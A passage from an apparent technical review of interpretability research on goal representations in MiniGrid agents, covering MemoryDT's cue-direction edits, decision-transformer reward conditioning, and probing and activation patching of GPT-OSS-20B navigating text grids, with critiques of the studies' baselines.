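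The same is true of *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which adds 162 tasks to BabyAI that use "and", "or" and "not". Its agent picks up a red key, for example, by combining a learned value function for red objects with another for keys. A value function estimates expected future reward. LISA falls between a built-in code and a learned one, because its designers imposed a limited set of codes but left their meaning to training. On the robot tasks, Garg and colleagues found codes for whole tasks but could not identify any for reusable colours.

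Evidence that ordinary networks learn reusable parts comes mostly from behaviour. *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017) trained an agent on every colour and shape but only about 90% of their combinations, and reported that it generalised to the rest. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) found that such generalisation improved when training included more words and objects and the agent had a limited, moving view of its surroundings. Spilsbury and Ilin's ordinary transformer also performed fairly well on held-out objects. However, the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists generalising to new combinations of familiar parts as an open challenge.

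An agent can also respond to colour and shape separately without requiring both. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained ordinary networks without instructions to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then recorded which object each agent reached first in every pair from a set of 24. A simple model predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear cases by adding a value for its colour to a value for its shape. Shape usually had more influence on the choice than colour.

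Adding the values for color and shape makes a blue cross partly attractive to an agent trained to reach red crosses, whereas multiplying them, as Spilsbury and Ilin do, would give it a score near zero. Many of Brown and Young's agents never saw a second object during training, so they had no incentive to use both attributes. GoToLocal provides that incentive whenever a room contains both a red ball and a blue one.

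These choices don't show how the networks encode colour and shape internally. Milano and Nolfi's agent would be convenient to study because a single vector encodes its whole instruction. A researcher could take the vector for "go to the red ball", subtract the vector for "go to the red key", add the vector for "go to the blue key", and see whether the agent walks to a blue ball. If this also worked for combinations left out of training, it would be good evidence that the network had learned a reusable code for colour and used it to choose its target.

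## Changing a goal-related feature in a small MiniGrid agent

Bloom and Bailey (2023) had already edited a simpler agent in roughly this way. In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, they found a direction in a small transformer's input embeddings that separates keys from balls, and changed which way the agent turned by shifting its input along that direction. They studied only one small model and a close variant, but the work is still useful because it shows that an edit can control an agent's choice without settling whether the agent has a goal.

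### The Memory task

In the Memory task, the agent must remember the key or ball beside its starting cell and go to the matching object at the end of a corridor. The first object is the cue object, which Bloom and Bailey call the "instruction". The Farama Foundation's mission text is the same in every episode, "go to the matching object at the end of the hallway", so the agent must see the cue object to learn which object it needs.

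Two facts vary between episodes. Let *A* be 1 if the cue object is a key and 0 if it is a ball. Let *B* be 1 if the object on the left at the end of the corridor is the ball and 0 if it is the key.

| Cue object | End of the corridor | *A* | *B* | *A* XOR *B* | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key left, ball right | 1 | 0 | 1 | Left |
| Key | Ball left, key right | 1 | 1 | 0 | Right |
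| Ball | Key left, ball right | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Ball | Ball left, key right | 0 | 1 | 1 | Left |

The agent should turn left when *A* XOR *B* is 1, which happens when exactly one of the two is 1. As in the two-by-two design with the red ball and the blue key, neither fact alone helps predict the turn, but changing either one always reverses it.

The shortest solution takes six actions: four steps forward, a turn and one more step. In Bloom and Bailey's version, the agent can see both objects at the end of the corridor from its starting cell. The cue object starts beside the agent and drops out of view after the first step, so the agent has to rely on an earlier observation of the cue when it reaches the end of the corridor.

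### An agent trained on successes and failures

The agent, MemoryDT, is a decision transformer, a transformer trained on recorded episodes to predict actions given a target reward. To make these recordings, Bloom (2023, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*) first trained a different network by reinforcement learning until it solved the task reliably, then recorded 24,000 episodes of its play. In a third of them, the network chose actions with its normal probabilities. In the rest, Bloom raised the sampling temperature to 5, which divides the network's scores by 5 before the softmax, making its choices much more random. The recordings therefore contain wrong turns and recoveries as well as direct routes.

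At each step, MemoryDT receives an observation and a requested reward. During training, the requested reward is the reward that the recorded agent went on to earn. Afterwards, the researcher can set it to any value. To request the best possible result, the researcher sets it to 0.892, the reward MiniGrid's formula gives for six steps out of a limit of 50. If it is set to 0, the reward for failure, MemoryDT usually turns the wrong way and walks to the wrong object.

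The network has three layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and its input covers the last nine time steps. Each observation is a 7 × 7 × 20 array in MiniGrid's one-hot encoding. Each of the 980 slots has its own learned vector, or embedding, and the network adds up the embeddings of the slots that contain a 1:

*O* = Σ *I*(*i*, *j*, *c*) *f*(*i*, *j*, *c*)

Here *i* and *j* are the column and row of a cell, *c* is the slot, *I* is the 1 or 0 in the input, and *f* is the embedding. At the start of training, the embeddings of a key in different cells are unrelated, so the network has to learn any connection between them. Because *O* is a plain sum, only the layers above can combine the cue with the layout to find the correct turn.

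MemoryDT follows almost the same routine every time, with one exception. When the cue object is a key, the key is on the left and the requested reward is high, the network does not strongly favor any one action at the end of the corridor. If it always takes its most probable action, it turns right twice, which brings the cue object back into view, then turns right once more and walks to the key.

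### Finding a direction for the cue object

Bloom and Bailey tested in five steps whether the network had learned a general feature for "the cue object is a key", which no single input slot represents.

1. They calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of key and ball embeddings and grouped the similar ones. A key and a ball in the same cell, which can never occur together, tended to have embeddings pointing in opposite directions.
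2. They worked out where the agent would have to stand to see an object in each cell. One group consisted of cells where the cue object appears. With columns and rows counted from 0 and the agent at (3, 6), these were (2, 6), directly to its left at the start; (4, 2) and (4, 3), where the cue object appears when the agent looks back down the corridor; and (0, 5), where it appears if the agent turns left partway along.
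3. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the key and ball embeddings for these cells. PCA finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. For vectors *e*₁, *e*₂, … with mean *ē*, it is the unit vector *v* that maximises Σᵢ (*v* · (*eᵢ* − *ē*))². The second component does the same among directions at right angles to the first.
4. They checked how the objects scored on each component. On the first, keys fell on one side and balls on the other, whichever cell they were in. This is the cue direction.
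5. They took the dot product of the cue direction with the key and ball embeddings for all 49 cells. Keys and balls had scores of similar size and opposite sign in many cells where the cue object might appear.

The first component explained 60% of the variance, and the first two together 85.12%. For a handful of random vectors of this length, the first component would explain about a quarter or less, so the shared direction is a result of training. Bloom and Bailey could not interpret the second component, which partly distinguished the starting view from the view looking back, but in opposite ways for keys and balls.

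However, PCA found separate directions for the arrangement of the objects at the end of the corridor, one when they were seen from the start and another when they were seen from the end, with only a faint sign of a shared direction. The network had thus learned a fairly general code for the cue object, but not for the location of the matching object.

### Decoys and direct edits

Suppose a key in a cue cell contributes +1 along the cue direction and a ball contributes −1. Because the embeddings add up, replacing a key cue with a ball changes the total from +1 to −1. Leaving the key in place and adding balls in two other cue cells also gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the agent should act as if the cue object had been a ball, even though the key is still there.

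Bloom and Bailey tested this on episodes in which the agent had walked forward four times and was about to turn. They added decoys to the first observation at (0, 5), at (4, 2), or in both cells, always of the type opposite to the cue object. They added only the embedding for the object's type and not the one for its colour. They then measured *L*, the network's score for turning left minus its score for turning right, before the softmax, and calculated how much of the effect of really swapping the cue object the decoys had reproduced:

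restored effect = (*L* with decoys − *L* originally) / (*L* with cue swapped − *L* originally)

A value of 0 means the decoys had no effect, and 1 means they worked as well as the swap. Across the four rows of the truth table, each with a high and a zero requested reward, two decoys restored up to 0.92 of the effect, and mostly between 0.80 and 0.90. Bloom and Bailey found that the two decoys did not move the total as far along the cue direction as the swap did, which probably explains the shortfall.

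Decoys also change the input in other ways, so their effect might not come from the cue direction. To test this, Bloom and Bailey directly changed the first observation's value along that direction, without adding objects, and plotted *L* against it. The curves closely resembled those from the decoy experiment, and Bloom and Bailey concluded that the cue direction entirely explains the decoys' effect. That is a little strong, since they compared the curves by eye and did not try a change of the same size in a random direction, or decoys in cells where the cue direction is weak. But a random disturbance would be unlikely to reproduce the same curves in so many situations.

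The decoys also worked on a second model with a different kind of MLP, trained on the same recordings. In this model, two decoys came closer to the effect of the swap and sometimes exceeded it. The cue direction is therefore not specific to one training run, though two similar networks trained on the same data might be expected to learn similar features.

All these edits act on the network's input, so changing the cue direction is close to showing the agent a different object. Edits succeed more easily there than in the middle of a network, where other parts may already hold a copy of the information. This may partly explain why these edits worked when single-layer edits to a language model in MiniGrid did not.

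### Where the edits failed

With the key on the left and a high requested reward, reversing the cue direction did not reverse the preferred turn. Bloom and Bailey did not explain this, but the agent's look-back routine is a plausible reason. Turning right is correct when the cue object is a ball. With a key, the agent should end up on the left, but that routine also begins with a right turn. The preferred action could therefore be the same in both cases even if the agent would reach different objects. *L* covers only one decision, but letting each episode continue after the edit would have tested this explanation.

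In about half of the cases, adding a single decoy restored about half of the effect, as expected if the two decoys' effects added up. In others, it did almost nothing. The effect also depended on which cell the decoy was in. In one case, with a ball as the cue object, the ball on the left and a requested reward of 0, adding a key at (0, 5) had 0.43 of the effect of adding both keys, while adding one at (4, 2) had only 0.03. The second model had the same imbalance in the same case.

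The shape of the curves varied too. In some situations *L* changed roughly linearly as the cue direction changed, and in others it switched more abruptly, so the network may use different mechanisms for different rows of the truth table. Bloom and Bailey did not trace these mechanisms. In earlier patching experiments, Bloom had found that information about the cue object moved straight from the first observation to the latest one, from which the network predicts its action. It remained unknown how the network combines that information there with the layout and the requested reward.

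### Requested reward as a steering input

The requested reward lets a researcher change an agent's behaviour without editing its activations at all. Bloom had studied it before MemoryDT in a smaller model trained on Dynamic Obstacles, the room with moving balls. Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, describes a decision transformer with one layer that sees only the current observation and the requested reward. Its behaviour depended on whether the request was −1 (a collision), 0 (running out of time) or 0.90 (reaching the goal square):

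| Requested reward | −1 | 0 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids moving balls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the goal square | Yes | Yes | No |

To find out which components produced these behaviours, Bloom replaced each component's output with its average, one component at a time. The layer has an MLP and two attention heads, which carry information from one input to another. Without the first head, the model entered the goal square from above even when the request was −1. Without the second, it hit moving balls even when the request was 0.90. Without the MLP, it approached the goal square from the left when the request was −1.

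This looks like a neat division of labour, but it doesn't show that the model represents a goal. The goal square's fixed position and colour give the model many ways to recognise it. The model also received MiniGrid's integer codes as if they were quantities. For the cell straight ahead, the input's direct contribution to stepping forward instead of turning right was about

0.27 × type − 0.742 × colour

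which gives −3.17 for a grey wall (type 2, colour 5), 0.14 for a blue ball (type 6, colour 2) and 1.42 for the green goal square (type 8, colour 1). The model avoided walls strongly partly because grey happens to have the highest colour code. Bloom calls the analysis "not … super rigorous" and its success in such a tiny model only weak evidence that the methods would work on more complicated ones.

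Requested reward is also imprecise, because MiniGrid's standard reward formula combines success with speed. A reward of 0.5, for example, means a slow success. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) replaces the standard reward for this reason, though it still uses the Memory task with the same 20-slot input. MemoryDT learned to succeed or fail on request, but it never learned the relationship between requested reward and speed.

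Later work on simulated robots found a more general weakness. According to *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024), standard decision transformers attend mostly to observations and little to the requested reward, so they can obtain a different reward from the one requested. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports an improvement of about 10% from separating the requested reward from the rest of the input sequence, where repeated copies of it are largely redundant. MemoryDT has the same redundancy. Its only reward comes at the end of an episode, so the requested value stays the same throughout.

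### A goal or a remembered fact?

There is a good case for calling the cue direction a goal representation. Changing it from key to ball changes which object the agent approaches. It doesn't encode a particular action, because the same change can switch a left turn to a right turn or the reverse, depending on the layout. As long as the requested reward is high, the cue direction plays the same role as the words "red ball" in a BabyAI instruction.

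The requested reward breaks this link. Apart from the exceptions already described, MemoryDT behaves as follows:

| Cue object | Requested reward | Object the agent approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 0.892 | Key |
| Key | 0 | Ball |
| Ball | 0.892 | Ball |
| Ball | 0 | Key |

The cue direction is better described as a remembered fact, "the cue object was a key", than as the goal "go to the key". The network computes the observation's embedding from the observation alone, and the requested reward enters separately, so the direction has the same value in the first two rows even though the agent approaches a different object in each. The network combines the remembered fact with the layout and the requested reward to select an action.

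That leaves open whether MemoryDT has a goal representation somewhere else. One of its later layers could combine the cue object with the requested reward to represent "go to the key", and the model could then use the key's position to choose "left" or "right". Or MemoryDT could compute "left" or "right" directly from the cue object, the requested reward and the layout, without representing the object to reach. A linear probe could help distinguish these possibilities. To support the first, a single probe direction would have to predict which object the agent will approach across all four rows of the table and both layouts. Changing the activations along that direction should then send the agent to the other object, whatever the cue object or the requested reward.

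Bloom's observations of MemoryDT slightly favour the more direct route. If a user forces the agent to turn the wrong way at the end of the corridor, it usually carries on forward instead of turning back. An agent that was still trying to reach the key would correct the mistake. But MemoryDT also learned from very random play, and Bloom suggests that an unexpected move can make it start imitating the more random agent, which may be why it doesn't turn back. The look-back routine favours the less direct route, since the agent checks the cue object again before choosing, though it may have copied this from its recordings too.

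The Memory task makes an agent's goal hard to identify. An agent that always tries to succeed needs to retain only one bit about the cue object, and that bit could equally mean "I saw a key" or "I am going to the key". *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), which used a similar corridor, suggests that imitation often produces memories this small. Most of the trained agents that remembered enough to choose correctly retained exactly the information in the cue, such as one bit for two possible cues, although a few retained up to half a bit more.

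### Work since 2023

Bloom and Bailey planned to trace MemoryDT's circuits and explain how it uses the requested reward, and the project's documentation lists BabyAI as a further step. No published analysis of these circuits seems to have followed. In *Reflections on My First Year of AI Safety Research*, Bailey (2024) credits Bloom with almost all of the analysis and describes leaving this research for a job with the UK government's AI task force. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about larger models from one with just over a million parameters.

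Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, studied memory in an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. Sobotka extracted small circuits that kept the agent's full performance with as little as 0.16% of its parameters, and used them to edit its behaviour with an average success rate of 90%. This goes further than the MemoryDT work in locating the parts of a network that matter for memory, but a circuit that controls behaviour could contain either a remembered fact or a goal.

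A new version of the Memory task could separate what the agent saw from what it has to reach, without using the requested reward. *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) added coloured floor tiles to the corridor. Stepping on a purple tile swaps which object is correct without moving either one, so an agent that has seen a key and crossed one purple tile must go to the ball. With corridors of varying length and only purple tiles, the paper's agent succeeded in 94% of episodes and an ordinary LSTM in 93%, both learning from pixels. With more complicated combinations of tiles, success rates fell to between 53% and 69%.

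Shchendrigin and colleagues probed their own agent design in a simpler maze, but not these MiniGrid agents. In the maze, the cue is a number meaning "left" or "right", and an equivalent marker can reverse it. At the junction, linear probes on the agent's recurrent state recovered the original cue, whether the marker had reversed it, and the required turn, all with 100% accuracy. The agent had therefore kept both the original cue and the updated answer. When the maze had three kinds of marker, the probes still recovered the original cue with 98% accuracy, but the required turn with only 70%, or 87% using only successful episodes.

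The required turn is also the agent's next action at that point, so these probes can't distinguish a goal from a chosen move. Probes in the MiniGrid version could, because the matching object may be on either side. A researcher could look for a direction in the agent's activations that encodes which object it must now reach, check that the encoded object changes when the agent crosses a purple tile, and reverse the direction before the agent gets to the junction. If the agent then went to the other object in both layouts, while a probe still recovered the original cue, the edit would have changed the agent's target without changing its memory of the cue.

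## A language model navigating MiniGrid in text

MemoryDT and most of the other agents discussed so far learned from episodes of the same task they were later tested on. A language model learns mainly from text, and researchers give it a goal in its prompt. In a paper released in February 2026 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate MiniGrid mazes. They tested its behaviour, probed its activations and then patched them. OpenAI made the model's weights public in 2025, so anyone can examine its activations.

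### The task

The prompt shows the whole grid as rows of symbols, with "#" for a wall, an underscore for an open cell, "A" for the agent and "G" for the goal. Each cell takes up exactly one token, the unit of text that the model processes. The prompt also includes a key to the symbols, an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and the four available moves (up, down, left and right). Unlike an ordinary MiniGrid agent, this one has no heading and never has to turn. The model writes some reasoning and then answers with a single move, and the next prompt shows the updated grid. Every prompt repeats the instruction and shows the goal's location, so the agent doesn't have to remember either.

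The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with six wall densities from an open room to a maze with no loops. Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the agent ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. Each run was limited to 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest path. If the shortest path takes 10 steps, the agent has 15. It can then take at most two steps the wrong way and still reach the goal, because each one also requires a step back.

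They set the model's reasoning effort to "low" because it often failed to finish reasoning within 10,000 tokens on large, dense grids. The results therefore come from a small model using limited reasoning.

### Accuracy on harder and rearranged grids

The agent moved optimally less often as the grids became harder. On average, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest path in 7 × 7 grids, compared with 78.7% in 15 × 15 grids. Density made a bigger difference, with accuracy falling from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes without loops. Part of that fall occurs because mazes offer fewer optimal moves, regardless of the agent's skill. An agent moving at random would be right up to half the time in an open room, where two of the four moves usually bring it closer to the goal, but only a quarter of the time in a maze without loops, where just one move is optimal.

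The agent also did worse when it was farther from the goal. But once Arghal and colleagues accounted for grid size and density, distance mattered only in the larger grids.

Arghal and colleagues then altered the grids in ways that keep the shortest path the same length. They rotated each grid by 90 degrees, reflected it, transposed it (exchanging rows and columns), or swapped the agent's starting cell with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's success rate or accuracy (*p*-values from 0.179 to 0.949), and the effects were small. They conclude that the agent responds to the structure of the task and not to incidental features of a particular grid.

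The test may not be able to show that much. Suppose the agent were much better at reaching goals on its right than on its left. Reflecting a grid moves goals on the right to the left and vice versa. If the original grids contain equal numbers of each, the agent will do worse on half of the reflected grids and better on the other half, and the average difference will be zero despite the bias. The test is more informative if the original goals tend to be in one part of the grid. Comparing the size of the differences, regardless of direction, with the differences between two sets of runs on the *same* grid would detect the bias in either case.

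### Useless keys

Three other environments add a key. In one, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, and the agent picks up the key by stepping on it. The agent succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal, so it can handle a subgoal that the task requires.

Another environment has a key but no door, so the key is useless. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but collected the key in 17% of them. Fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those were towards the key. There was no matching grid without a key for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the non-optimal moves would have gone in that direction anyway.

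The last environment is the one with two equally short paths and paired grids, so it does have such a control. The agent collected the useless key in 67.3% of runs, more often than one would expect if it chose evenly between the paths. But it may favour one path for other reasons, and Arghal and colleagues don't report how often it took the same path when the key was absent. Their paired grids would provide that figure, which is the right comparison. The agent succeeded slightly less often with the key present (71.4%) than without it (75.5%), but that gap could easily be chance.

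They suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. A simpler explanation is the prompt itself, which describes how keys and doors work, includes an example grid with both, and states under the heading "Important" that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. The model may misread this passage as an instruction to collect the key. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by removing the passage, or by keeping it and replacing the key with an object that isn't associated with progress.

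The agent doesn't always take the shortest path to the goal, and its detours have a pattern. Behaviour alone can't show whether the agent briefly adopts the key as a target or wrongly expects to need it.

### Reading a map from the end of the prompt

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's residual stream at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason. These tokens are fixed markers that end the user's message and open the model's reply, so they are the same for every grid. Any information about the grid in their activations must have come from earlier tokens through attention heads.

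The probe receives these activations, *h*, together with the column *x* and row *y* of one cell. It predicts whether that cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, or lies outside the grid. Arghal and colleagues padded the smaller grids to 15 × 15 and used the last label for the padding, which lets a single probe cover all five sizes. They trained a linear probe and an MLP with 1,024 hidden units. Applying a probe to every cell produces the cognitive map, a picture of the grid reconstructed from the activations.

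The results below come from a middle layer, before the model reasons. A poster by Arghal and colleagues gives the figures for each size:

| Grid | MLP accuracy | Linear accuracy | Goal recall (MLP) | Goal precision (MLP) | MLP's best guess for the goal is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 72.4% | 20.3% | 99% | 30% | 80% |
| 9 × 9 | 69.4% | 28.7% | 93% | 18% | 52% |
| 11 × 11 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 83% | 15% | 37% |
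| 13 × 13 | 70.7% | 27.6% | 94% | 9% | 40% |
| 15 × 15 | 69.0% | 39.1% | 87% | 7% | 20% |

The paper compares the MLP's accuracy of about 70% with the linear probe's 39.1%. The poster shows that 39.1% was the linear probe's best result, which it reached on the largest grids.

High recall with low precision means that the probe marks many cells as the goal and usually includes the right one. On 15 × 15 grids, a recall of 87% and a precision of 7% mean that the probe marks about 12 cells as the goal in every grid. This is partly because of how Arghal and colleagues trained the probe. Goals are rare, so they repeated examples of rare classes until every class was equally common. If there are about a hundred open cells for every goal, each goal counts about a hundred times, and the probe marks a cell as the goal once the activations indicate about a 1% chance that it is one. When they trained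 a separate probe for each grid size, precision rose for both the agent and the goal, but recall dropped substantially on the three largest sizes.

The last column of the table avoids this problem by using only the cell that the probe rates most likely to be the goal. That cell is correct 80% of the time on the smallest grids and 20% on the largest, where it is still less than two steps from the true goal on average. If goals were spread evenly over the 13 × 13 cells inside the outer wall, always guessing the centre would be off by about 6.5 steps on average. The activations therefore seem to encode roughly where the goal is, and this result is the study's best evidence that they do.

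The overall accuracy is much weaker evidence, because one can guess most cells from their coordinates and the grid's size. MiniGrid surrounds every grid with a wall. The published recall and precision figures imply that an average 11 × 11 grid had about 59 wall cells, 40 of them on the border, and 60 open cells. Labeling every border cell "wall" and every other cell "open" would be right for 100 of the 121 cells, or 83%, compared with the MLP's 74.7%.

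The rule would never find the agent or the goal. Averaging recall over the four kinds of cell, so that rare kinds count as much as common ones, gives the MLP 79% and the rule 42%. But the MLP may do little better than the rule on walls. Marking only the border as wall would find 40 of the 59 walls, or 68%, the same as the MLP's recall for walls on grids of this size. Arghal and colleagues also conclude that the model does not represent walls in detail.

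### After the model has reasoned

Arghal and colleagues repeated the probing at the tokens that follow the model's reasoning, just before its answer. On 11 × 11 grids, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Recall fell from 83% to 56% for the goal, from 85% to 55% for the agent and from 81% to 51% for open cells. Recall for walls stayed at 68%, as one would expect if the probe was finding most of them from their coordinates.

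They suggest that reasoning reorganises the model's representations, so that information about the next move replaces information about the grid. That fits the probe results, but the model may not have lost the grid information. A transformer keeps the activations of earlier tokens, and later tokens can access them through attention, so the goal's location may still be available at the end of the prompt, and in the grid itself, even if the last few tokens don't encode it.

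### Is the map encoded non-linearly?

The large gap between the two probes led Arghal and colleagues to conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. The design of the linear probe makes this conclusion unsafe. For each class *c*, such as "goal" or "open", the probe computes the score

*z*_c = *w*_c · *h* + *u*_c *x* + *v*_c *y* + *b*_c

and chooses the class with the highest score. The boundary between "goal" and "open" is where their scores are equal:

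(*w*_goal − *w*_open) · *h* + (*u*_goal − *u*_open) *x* + (*v*_goal − *v*_open) *y* + (*b*_goal − *b*_open) = 0

For any given activations, this is a straight line across the grid. Its slope depends only on the *u* and *v* weights, which are the same for every grid after training. The activations appear only in the first term, so they can shift the line but can't rotate or bend it.

A five-cell corridor with the goal in the middle shows why that is a problem. The correct labels are open, open, goal, open, open. Moving along the corridor, the difference between the probe's scores for "goal" and "open" rises or falls at a constant rate, so it can change sign at most once. Labeling every cell correctly would take two sign changes, so the linear probe must get at least one cell wrong, even if one of the numbers in *h* is the goal's position.

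The linear probe has the same trouble with the outer wall, which lies on both sides of the open cells. Its accuracy looks even worse because it was trained on equally common classes. On 11 × 11 grids it scored 31.6%, although answering "wall" for every cell would score about 49%. An MLP can combine the activations with the coordinates, so it can check whether the queried cell matches an encoded position. The MLP's advantage could come entirely from that ability, even if the goal's position is encoded linearly.

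A fairer test would give every cell *k* its own weights, use only the activations as input, and compare the scores

*s*_k = *w*_k · *h* + *b*_k

The probe would then choose the cell with the highest score as the goal's location. This works if the network has a separate direction for each possible location. It also works if the network encodes only the goal's column *p* and row *q* along two directions. The probe can then give the cell in column *i* and row *j* the score

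*ip* + *jq* − (*i*² + *j*²)/2

which equals −[(*i* − *p*)² + (*j* − *q*)²]/2 plus an amount that is the same for every cell. The score is therefore highest where *i* = *p* and *j* = *q*, at the goal.

If this probe located the goal about as well as the MLP, the information would be linearly decodable. If it did much worse despite plenty of training data, that would support the claim that the encoding is non-linear. The probe would need a lot of data because each interior cell of a 15 × 15 grid would contain the goal in only about 0.6% of cases. For walls and open cells, researchers could train a separate linear classifier for each cell.

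One of Arghal and colleagues' results already points towards a linear code. They trained both kinds of probe to predict the length of the shortest path to the goal. The linear probe had an *R*² of 0.42 before reasoning and 0.47 after, compared with 0.40 and 0.36 for the MLP. The MLP's average error was slightly smaller (3.16 steps compared with 3.40 before reasoning, and 2.67 compared with 3.13 after). Most of the gap between the probes therefore disappears on this task, where neither needs a cell's coordinates as input. However, larger grids tend to have longer paths, so either probe could do fairly well by detecting the size of the grid. Scoring each size separately would show how much of the result depends on distance itself.

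Earlier work that Arghal and colleagues cite also gives reason for caution. In 2023, researchers found that a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello had developed a representation of the board, and a second group then showed that a linear probe could decode it.

### Controls that would help

The study compares probes of different kinds and sizes but lacks the baselines that would show where their accuracy comes from. A probe given only the coordinates and grid size would measure how much one can guess without the model. It would also show whether goals were more common in some cells than others, which could inflate the 80% success rate on small grids.

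A random-weights baseline is also missing. An MLP with a thousand hidden units might extract a rough location even from an untrained transformer, so it is unclear how much of the map comes from training.

An observation baseline would be less useful, because a probe on the raw text could find the letter "G" every time. The result is interesting because information about the G's location reaches the end of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer.

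None of these baselines would show that the network treats the goal as its target, because "G" is always the destination. If the grid also contained a "K" and the prompt named one of the two as the destination, a probe for the destination would have to identify the letter named in the prompt rather than always locate "G".

### Decoding the next ten moves

Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the agent's plan. They trained small transformer probes to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same three tokens, using 3,000 runs for training and 300 for testing. The score for *N* moves is the share of runs in which the probe gets all of the first *N* right. They compared this score with random guessing among the four possible moves, which succeeds with probability 0.25^*N*.

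Their two-layer probe scored 41.5% on the first move using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from after it. The activations from after reasoning gave better results for up to four moves. For five or more, those from before reasoning did better, scoring 7.3% for five moves, 5.0% for six and 3.8% for seven. Guessing would get five moves right 0.1% of the time. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which reasoning makes the next move clearer but a longer plan less clear.

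Random guessing is too weak a baseline for long sequences, because an agent crossing a room often makes the same move several times in a row. Consider a probe that can decode only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, and predicts that the agent will keep repeating it. If the agent repeats its previous move 65% of the time, a figure chosen for illustration, this probe gets *N* moves right with probability 0.415 × 0.65^(*N*−1):

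| Moves | Random guessing | Decoding the first move and repeating it | Two-layer probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 0.006% | 3.1% | 3.8% |

The imaginary probe has no information about the plan beyond its first step, yet it does almost as well as the real one. The published scores therefore don't settle whether the activations contain a plan longer than one step. Arghal and colleagues could test this by measuring how often the agent repeats its moves, or by scoring the probe only on runs in which the agent changes direction.

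The scores for long sequences also depend on few runs, since 3.8% of the 300-run test set is about 11 runs. The average plan in the test set was 4.93 moves long, so sequences of six or seven moves extend past the end of many plans. Even at the first move, the probes' scores vary by a few points for no obvious reason. For example, a one-layer probe scored 45.5% before reasoning, better than the two-layer probe.

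Decoding the first move is more convincing, but it may not require a plan. If the probe can detect only that the goal is above and to the right of the agent, picking either of the two moves toward it would be right about half the time in an open room. The score before reasoning could therefore come from the goal's rough location. By the end of its written reasoning, the model has reached a choice, and Arghal and colleagues note that it then gives one move a probability close to 1. The network must contain the information that decides the move by then, so a score of 66.5% means that much of this information is missing from the three tokens the probe reads, or that the probe fails to extract it.

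### Patching one layer or all of them

The probes don't show whether the model uses any of this information, so Arghal and colleagues tested that by activation patching. They built counterfactual pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs in which the agent chose an optimal move in each grid and no move was optimal in both. A patch that transferred the relevant information should therefore have changed the agent's move.

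They patched four sets of tokens: the whole grid, only the cells that differed, the tokens just before the reasoning and the tokens just after it. They patched each set at an early, a middle and a late layer, one layer at a time. The predicted move never changed in 456 such runs, but it always changed when they patched all the layers at once. In 144 control runs, where the same move was right in both grids, patching never changed the move, so the procedure doesn't seem to disrupt the model.

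Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information behind the choice is spread across layers, with no single tested layer controlling it. The failure of the single-layer patches supports this, but the success of the all-layer patches adds little evidence. Information about the grid reaches later tokens only through the activations of the grid's tokens, so replacing those activations in every layer amounts to putting the other grid in the prompt. Patching every layer at the token just before the move is also certain to work, because the model computes its answer from that token's final activations.

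According to the paper's main text, all-layer patches worked only at these two places, the grid and the token just before the move, but according to its appendix they always worked. If the main text is right, replacing every layer's activations at the end of the prompt, where the probe finds the cognitive map, doesn't change the move. The model would then not need the map there to choose its move, perhaps because it can attend to the grid again while it reasons.

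The written reasoning may also explain the failures. If it stays in place while researchers patch the grid, it still describes the original grid and probably names a move, which the model can copy. Having the model reason again after each patch would remove this problem. Patching blocks of neighbouring layers would also show how many layers it takes to change the move. Beckmann and colleagues redirected their taxi model by changing its encoded position or heading, but that model chooses each turn without writing reasoning first.

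### How well language models now handle grids

Arghal and colleagues showed the agent the whole grid partly because it had done badly in early tests with a limited view. Each cell was hidden until the agent came within three cells of it with nothing in the way. The agent also received the history of its moves and the conversation so far. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, walked into walls and returned to dead ends it had already found. More reasoning effort didn't help, nor did including its earlier reasoning in the conversation. The larger GPT-OSS-120B rarely considered backtracking in its reasoning. GPT-5.1-Thinking, one of the strongest models at the time, avoided walls but still revisited dead ends and seldom reasoned about its past moves.

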